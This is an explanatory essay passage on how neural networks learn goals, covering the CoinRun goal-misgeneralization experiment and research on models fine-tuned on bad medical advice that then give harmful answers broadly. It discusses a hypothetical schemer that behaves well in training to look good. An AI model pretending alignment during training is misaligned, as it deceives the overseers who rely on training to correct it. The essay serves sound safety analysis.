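The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay compares this explanation with an early experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network to collect a coin in CoinRun, a simple video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The network performed well in training, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

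So a network can learn the wrong goal from data that fit the right one. But placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem. An astronomical number of strange goals would still have fitted the training data, such as getting the coin in every level that came up in training and running left in all the others. If every goal that fitted the data were equally likely to be learned, changing a few levels would hardly have helped. "Go right" and "get the coin" seem to be among the few goals that training was likely to produce, and the changed levels ruled out the first.

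The same remedy might not work on a schemer. Moving the coin penalizes a network that has only learned to go right, but a schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, to look good in training. Byrnes makes this point in his comment, and adds that such scheming is far beyond the networks that play CoinRun. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training strongly favors some goals over others, but it provides little evidence about whether training would favor an honest model over one capable of pretending.

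Researchers have since studied such preferences in language models. A model trained further on bad medical advice can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects, although nothing in the new data required that. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues compared this general solution with a narrow one, in which the model gives bad advice only about medicine. They produced the narrow solution by penalizing changes to the model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the general solution, which fitted the bad advice more efficiently and was less affected by disturbances to the weights.

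Belrose and Pope argue that networks don't overfit because training favours general patterns. Here the same kind of preference spread a harmful pattern beyond the examples that taught it. How a model generalizes therefore seems to depend on what its data have in common and on what it had already learned. Soligo and colleagues chose data that were harmful to begin with, so their results are better evidence of how far bad behaviour spreads than of how often ordinary training produces it.
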